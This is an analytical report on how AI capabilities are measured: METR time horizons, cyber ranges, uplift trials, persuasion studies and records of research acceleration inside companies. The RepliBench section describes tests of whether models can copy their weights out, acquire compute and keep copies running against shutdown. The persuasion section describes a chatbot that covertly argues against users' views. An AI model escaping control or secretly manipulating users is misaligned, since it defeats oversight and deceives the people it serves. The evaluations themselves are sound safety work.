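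An agent could therefore be useful to a criminal who attacks hundreds of companies with it long before it could tamper with its developer's work unnoticed. One visible mistake while tampering might lead to its removal.

### From one hour to more than 16

When Kwa and colleagues published their results in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. The 80% time horizons followed a similar trend but were roughly one-fifth as long.

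In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the differences to the new selection of tasks and to chance, so time horizons have the same weakness as capability indexes in that both depend on what their makers include.

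| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1¾ hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1¼ to 3⅓ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5⅓ hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

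The first four rows come from the January revision. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical method that lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%.

The intervals widen because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of where its ability ended. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. The time horizon grew twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.3 months. But the doubling time would be 5.2 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was five hours, and two months if it was 66 hours.

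METR (2026) reports that even the expanded task set was nearly saturated by February, a month after its release. Mythos Preview then reached the set's practical limit. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) describes an excited reaction online to the 16-hour result, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at long software tasks, but it doesn't reliably show how much better.

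METR responded with harder tasks that were more open-ended and much longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these tasks to estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original paper's seven-month rate.

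However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

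By Lee's figures, the time horizon of the best models rose from four minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that range lies in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, where success rates hardly change with task length, so much of the growth was probably easier than it looked. Fithian found a nearly straight relationship outside the flat stretch, which makes the more recent doublings better evidence of steady progress. His result also weakens the worked example, because the 80% time horizon of Opus 4.5 lies at the edge of the flat stretch, where a small error in the measured success rate can move the 80% point by a large factor.

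### Tasks that need judgment

A program can grade the tasks in the original set, and developers can train models on similar work by automatically rewarding correct results. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Progress on one kind of work might not carry over to the other.

METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In the first, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the second, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

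Models have still improved somewhat. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. The bar must be lower than usefulness, or the two findings would contradict each other. It would also help to know how many test designs by human researchers the same staff would call useful, since many human ideas fail too.

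These results are most relevant to automated research. An AI system that could write any program in a day but couldn't tell which experiment was worth running would speed up a research team without replacing it. That could still be enough to pass Anthropic's speed test. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Company data on real work also show a gap, which Naam considers very large in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

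METR no longer relies on a single figure when it tests a model before release. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The tasks included a contest in training a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments. METR had access to the model for ten business days, received no payment, and gave Anthropic a chance to edit the summary before approving the final text.

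### Automatic and human marking

Automatic marking can also overstate how well an agent does ordinary software work. METR found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. One of its comparisons used SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that had passed the automatic tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions.

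If maintainers rejected half of an agent's successful work at every task length, Opus 4.5 would have a 40% chance of producing acceptable work on a 27-minute task and a 25% chance on a 289-minute one. It would have no 50% time horizon, since even a task it always passed would yield acceptable work only half the time. But maintainers probably reject a smaller share of the work on very short tasks, where there is less to get wrong, so the true effect should be smaller.

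Human marking is a better guide than automatic tests to whether an agent could replace a software engineer, but it may be a worse guide to misuse. An attacker doesn't care whether a malicious program is tidy or well documented as long as it runs, so a simple automatic test can be quite close to the attacker's standard. If an agent scores lower under human marking than on automatic tests, the drop can therefore be good evidence against full automation of research but little evidence about hacking.

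### The expenditure horizon

Time horizons don't measure what an agent costs to run. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the length of tasks the best agents can complete triples each year and their costs also triple, their cost relative to people stays the same. If costs grow faster than that, part of the rise in time horizons comes from spending disproportionately more on computing.

The AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. If so, ten attempts at a task would cost less than a third of what a person would. Cost would then not prevent agents from replacing people on such tasks, even under a stricter limit than Anthropic's, which allows agents to cost up to five times as much as a person.

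But this estimate covers only the kinds of task that METR uses. In research, much of the money goes on computing power for experiments, so an agent that is cheap to run can still be expensive if it wastes experiments. METR (2026) argues that money is a more natural unit than time for comparing the resources that agents and people use, since both can spend it.

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget up to which an AI agent is better value than a person on a given problem, counting labour, experiments and the cost of running the model. Agents often make cheap early gains and then stop improving, while a person starts slowly but keeps finding improvements, so the person becomes the better choice once spending passes the horizon.

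METR first measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, where $0 means the agent was never better value than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls these early results underwhelming, but adds that the newest models could do better. Competing with people is also unusually hard in this contest, since skilled entrants have presumably already found most of the easy improvements.

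The expenditure horizon corrects a weakness of the time horizon. METR's ordinary tasks have a pass mark, and an agent gets no extra credit for exceeding it. The speedrun has no maximum score, so a measure based on it should take longer to saturate. However, one contest cannot represent all of AI research.

### Cyber ranges and replication tests

METR's tasks measure general skill at software work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built tests for particular dangers. One kind uses a cyber range, an isolated network of simulated computers that an agent can attack without harming anyone.

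The Institute's main range imitates a company's network and divides an attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control. With the same computing budget, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed nearly ten. Giving agents ten times the budget improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

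If failures are independent, an agent that completes a 32-step task 30% of the time is about 96% reliable at each step, and an attacker who could run it ten times would have a 97% chance of at least one success. But if the 30% figure comes from three successes in ten test runs, it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

A cyber range comes much closer to a capability threshold than an exam on computer security does, because the agent has to complete every step of an attack. But the Institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so success there suggests only that a model can take over a weakly defended network it has already entered. OpenAI's High tier refers to "reasonably well-defended" targets, so the range alone couldn't show whether a model had met that part of the threshold. A second range,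 modelled on an industrial control system, was much harder for the models of early 2026, which averaged fewer than two of its seven steps. Stronger models have followed, including Astra, which OpenAI placed in its Critical cyber tier.

The Institute has also tested the abilities a model would need to spread outside human control. Its RepliBench, published in 2025, contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files out of a secure system, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. Together, these abilities closely resemble the autonomous replication milestone that METR's researchers proposed in 2023, but the Institute tests them separately.

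Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the original study. With ten attempts at each task, it succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine when the Institute used the hardest version of each task. Models could already rent computing power and copy files past simple security. They had more trouble passing some companies' identity checks for customers and setting up copies that would keep running for a long time.

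Some of those weaknesses offer more protection than others. A human accomplice could easily pass an identity check for the model, but might not be able to keep its copies running while people try to shut them down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and time horizons have grown more than sixteenfold since, so models' failures in 2025 are no longer very reassuring.

Success at separate parts can also overstate the danger. If a model had an 80% chance of completing each of the four parts, and failures were independent, it would complete the whole sequence only 41% of the time. The Institute can't safely test that sequence on the open internet.

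### Witkin's criticisms and METR's replies

METR's chart of time horizons is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, but Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers or endanger people.

The first limitation is that the tasks in METR's tests are unrealistic. An agent deals with no colleagues or rivals, rarely has to use scarce resources efficiently, and is seldom punished for a mistake. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged these differences. The missing conditions are also common in dangerous tasks, where a target may fight back and an error can expose the attacker.

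To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the surroundings changed during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is good evidence that progress is not confined to artificial puzzles. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work, because a program could grade even the messiest tasks. The weak results on judgment tasks in November suggest that Witkin was at least partly right.

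His second objection is that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR replies that most of its testers were experienced professionals, and that they resembled new employees or freelancers who didn't know the project. It accepts that an expert familiar with the work would usually be faster. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The same task might therefore take one hour or ten, depending on who does it.

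If METR's human times were all ten times too long, every time horizon would be ten times too high, but the doubling time would stay the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow tenfold in about a year, enough to cancel the error. Witkin's objection therefore weakens any single figure more than it weakens the trend, unless the errors vary with task length. That is a serious possibility, because in the January revision METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and these long tasks determine the results of the strongest models.

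A more basic objection is that human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus considered the premise flawed, although he praised the care put into the tasks. Some work takes people a long time only because there is a lot of it. METR partly avoids this problem by excluding long tasks that consist of many short ones, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. Fithian's results also suggest that human time tracks difficulty for AI fairly well, except on tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes.

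Even if METR answered every objection, a time horizon would still be a benchmark result that depends, like any other, on the choice of tasks. Its advantage is that it is measured in human working time. Capability thresholds describe jobs, such as the work of a research team or an attack on a company, and people can estimate how long a job would take a skilled person, but they have no comparable way to convert it into an exam score.

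The conversion works only if the tasks resemble the job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine benchmarks and found that time horizons in other fields showed similar exponential growth but had very different lengths. In some fields, AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes at a time. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. A 16-hour time horizon in software is therefore a reason to test a model on a cyber range, but it is little help in judging whether the model could guide a novice through two days of laboratory work.

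## Controlled trials of what people can do with AI

Researchers can test whether an AI model could guide a novice through laboratory work by having novices use it. In a controlled trial, they randomly assign people to do the same tasks either with AI or with only the tools they would otherwise have. The uplift is how much better the group with AI does. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more determined, and researchers who simply compared them with non-users would attribute the effect of those traits to AI.

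Most misuse thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help, so a trial tests them more directly than a quiz, where the model answers clear questions that an expert has written. A novice in a trial has to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice by hand.

But the tasks have to be harmless substitutes for making a weapon, and people can reasonably disagree about how similar they are.

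Trials are also slow. A researcher who worked on the largest biology trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that it took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the roughly $2.9 million it took to create the Lab-Bench biology test. Time is the bigger obstacle, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four leading models came out while the trial was under way. The researcher therefore suggests running perhaps two large trials a year and using benchmarks to check each model in between. This makes sense for a company that can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, but less sense for one that lets people download its models, because it can't take them back.

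### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The virus was harmless, and participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most earlier laboratory trials were brief or had at most ten participants.

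Of these people, 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available to them in the last few weeks of the trial.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
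| Completion rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter to AI more than doubling it. So few people finished that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

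The results for individual steps are more informative. People with AI were more likely to reach each of 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Still, AI probably helped a little, and models of that period are unlikely to have had a very large effect on ordinary novices.

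### Why test scores suggested more

Before the trial, o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, answering troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22% on the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help. The forecasters understandably expected such models to make novices much better in the laboratory.

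A second trial, conducted entirely on computers, did find a large uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology-related tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The sample was also small, and assignment was only partly random because ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI.

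The difference between the two trials suggests that novices can use AI to answer questions much more easily than to get an experiment to work. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions on biology tests, using technical terms that a novice might not know. A novice may also fail to recognise a wrong answer. Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, which may be why both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two-fifths of the people given AI never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

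OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing benchmarks often use images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of routine experiments.

But some of the failures had nothing to do with practical skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had chosen materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore up to 41%, rather than the 21% it had appeared to be.

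If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. But it is good evidence that a more accurate model could have helped considerably. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and are better at answering badly written questions.

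### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Its size depends on the baseline used for comparison. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 27.7% on the virology test. This was more than five times the 5.1% scored by novices with only the internet, but only about a quarter higher than the experts' 22.2%, and far below what the latest models score alone.

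How much AI helps also depends on the information people already have. In one of the eight tests, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the main scientific paper on the problem. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%, which is not a significant difference. AI may have helped on other tests largely because it found the kind of information that participants were given in this one. If so, a model adds little danger when an attacker can easily find the right paper, and more when finding it is the obstacle.

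Suppose a novice's chance of completing a harmful task is 2% with the internet alone, 6% with an older AI model that anyone can download, and 8% with a new one (these numbers are invented). The new model makes success four times as likely as with the internet alone, and a third more likely than with the older model. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs to compare it with the older one, which will remain available either way. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs the comparison with the internet alone, because it has to prepare for everything that AI has made possible.

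The smaller figure can also be misleading, because many small increases can add up to a large one. Developers therefore also need a fixed baseline, like those in the three main safety policies.

Active Site compared people who had AI with people who had the internet but no AI, so its trial measured the contribution of AI as a whole. A third group using an older model would have shown what the newest models added. METR's author says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward, though the extra group would need enough people to give a clear result.

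Uplift also has to be converted into risk. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely. One simple way to get this result is to assume that novices account for a quarter of the present risk and that the rest stays the same:

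0.75 + (0.25 × 5) = 2

The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but the example shows why a large uplift for one group does not necessarily raise the total risk by the same factor.

### Software developers who won't work without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The models are long out of date, but the trial is still a strong reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

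METR began a larger trial that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time in this trial by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

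METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI, and another avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

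A trial can understate how much AI speeds up work if developers withhold the tasks it would help with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 90% of the time on two of them and 5% on the other eight. The true average saving is 22%, but if the developer withholds the first two tasks, the trial will find a saving of only 5%.

Agents also make it harder for developers to say how long any one task took, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs, or run several at once. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned task.

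These problems can make it harder to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's High tier for self-improvement, for example, depends on how much AI helps the company's researchers, and the natural way to test that would be a trial inside the company. But if researchers there are as dependent on AI as METR's developers, the company may struggle to form a group that works without it.

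### Persuasion under different conditions

AI is very persuasive when people talk with it about a particular issue. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes about 19,000 conversations in which nearly 7,000 people talked with AI systems or with human persuaders, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts had researched their issues and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

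The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it when it was limited to human writing speed and message length.

A chatbot changed people's views on an economic policy much less during ordinary use than in a single, openly persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on the policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used a normal chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. The open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points, and the eight weeks of covert argument moved it by one point.

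The chatbot would look like a powerful tool for manipulation if only the open conversation were tested, but might look nearly harmless if only the covert version were. Kalla and his colleagues argue that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force people into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the effects measured in studies have appeared in the real world. That absence alone would be weak evidence, because successful covert persuasion is hard to notice, but the eight-week experiment tested for it directly and found very little.

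Still, a shift of one point across hundreds of millions of people could decide a close vote, if the effect is real and carries over from opinions on one policy to voting. If a company covertly influenced all of its users, the average opinion would move as far as if about one user in 21 agreed to an open conversation. Testers applying a threshold such as Google's level for manipulation would therefore need to specify how people will encounter the model and how many will do so.

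### Limits of the trials

The models Active Site tested were already out of date when its results appeared in February 2026, and in December they are more than a year behind the best. A finding that a model doesn't give novices dangerous help may therefore hold for only a few months. But if a trial does find such help, the model's successors will probably give at least as much, unless developers add safeguards. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

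Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. Other features made success harder. Participants could work only during four-hour sessions and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could spend months learning to use AI well. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

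An average can also hide the people who matter most. If AI did nothing for 99 novices but enabled one exceptionally able person to succeed, that person could be dangerous, yet a trial with 77 people using AI might well miss the effect.

Trials with experts would test different thresholds, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons, but they are harder to run. METR's author notes that expert teams are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and such work needs stricter oversight. Developers run some trials themselves. Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its 2025 decision to strengthen biological safeguards, and its later assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario.

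Uplift trials are least useful for judging systems that act without people, because the person can hold the model back. Zhang and colleagues found that the best AI model working alone scored 61% on Lab-Bench, compared with 42% for novices using AI. On Humanity's Last Exam the novices with AI did better, by 28% to 21%, so human involvement does not always lower scores. But a model that directly controlled laboratory equipment might achieve more than researchers would expect from any trial with novices, and they would need to test the model and equipment together to find out.

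## Records from inside AI companies and real incidents

Trials with volunteers take months and use substitute tasks, but AI companies can watch agents do real work every day. Their records show which jobs researchers give the agents, how often the agents finish them and how quickly each new model improves on the last. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study its records, and OpenAI and Google published some of theirs. That summer, models under test also broke into real computer systems.

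### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

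METR had unusually broad access. Its list, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, headcount, code counts, staff surveys, spending on agents and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI (perhaps 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)), but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said AI helped mostly by assisting researchers and that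 its fully autonomous contributions were still secondary.

The 80% figure is easy to misread. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then

speed without AI = 1 + (0.2 × 1) = 1.2 times the old speed

speed-up due to AI = 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67

By METR's best guess, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and the rest of the doubling would have happened anyway.

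METR had expected a smaller acceleration, because research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Progress in AI has also depended heavily on growing computation, so a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, although some disagreement remained. They also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but they were not confident about this because their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as they got more data.

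### Why a benchmark index became the main evidence

The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, AECI, which combines benchmark scores. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's speed test is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, and because AECI is the main public evidence on that question, this capability threshold has not replaced benchmarks.

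A claim about speed needs a scale that covers both old and new models. Code counts and spending measure how much effort goes into research, but not how much better the models become. An index gives every model a number, so METR could fit one line to the models before October 2025 and another to those after, and compare the slopes. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, reads the recent slope as 29 points a year. If that is right, the earlier slope must have been about 15 points a year.

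The other reason is that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

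That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but a less convincing one for withholding general measures such as how often agents succeed at their tasks, which OpenAI has published. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, and he may be right. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

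The index covers mostly tasks that are easy to check, so it may rise faster than the ability to do research. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, along with the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen again recently and AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

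The result also depends on how one draws the lines.

| Calculation | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, in its report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| dprkay, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.63 times |

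Anthropic's figure is lower than METR's because METR included newer models that the company had not released. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the low figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is not real, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

dprkay's line allows for a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model, followed by a smaller change in slope. A jump could come from a single decision to build a bigger model. A steeper slope that persists would fit better with AI continuing to speed up research. METR's data rule out a jump alone, but they fit dprkay's combination fairly well.

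### Other explanations for the acceleration

OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled when the company introduced its first reasoning models in late 2024. Epoch AI found that reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Nobody attributed the acceleration to coding agents, because they were still too weak.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024. Their rate of progress doubled about a year later, and Anthropic then caught up. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration could be a delayed gain from reasoning training that has been wrongly attributed to coding agents.

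OpenAI's index fits this account. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against the 14 points a year Epoch has measured for the industry since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different benchmarks, but a 17% increase is far less than a doubling. If agents alone could double the speed of progress, OpenAI's researchers, who use them heavily, should have seen a larger increase. However, OpenAI's figure is an average over a period that began well before its agents were doing most of their present work, so it could hide a recent acceleration.

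Another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is faster growth in spending and other inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that this appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam's summary of their analysis in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

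The acceleration is fairly well supported, but how much of it is due to AI is much less certain for anyone who cannot see the redacted evidence. If late reasoning training was the main cause, Anthropic's new slope should hold steady through 2027, but if AI is the main cause, the slope should keep getting steeper as the models improve.

### What agents finish at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which draws on records of its researchers using coding agents. For each task, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

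Agents' success rates generally rose from January to July, but people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

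According to the September post, several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is some of the post's more persuasive evidence that agents had taken over a real, though small, part of the work, because researchers had no reason to skip office hours just to make the models look good.

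The follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of attempts to write the software that runs finished models for users.

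*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the November report, adds that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day. The specialists who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra said the central ideas behind the models still came mostly from people, though one who worked on the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas.

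These records are more direct evidence than any benchmark of whether AI could replace a research staff, and they show that in October 2026 it couldn't. But an agent that fails at more than half of its longer tasks can still speed up a researcher who runs several agents at once and discards the failed work.

### Naam's 16 and nine minutes

The technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. For Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long.

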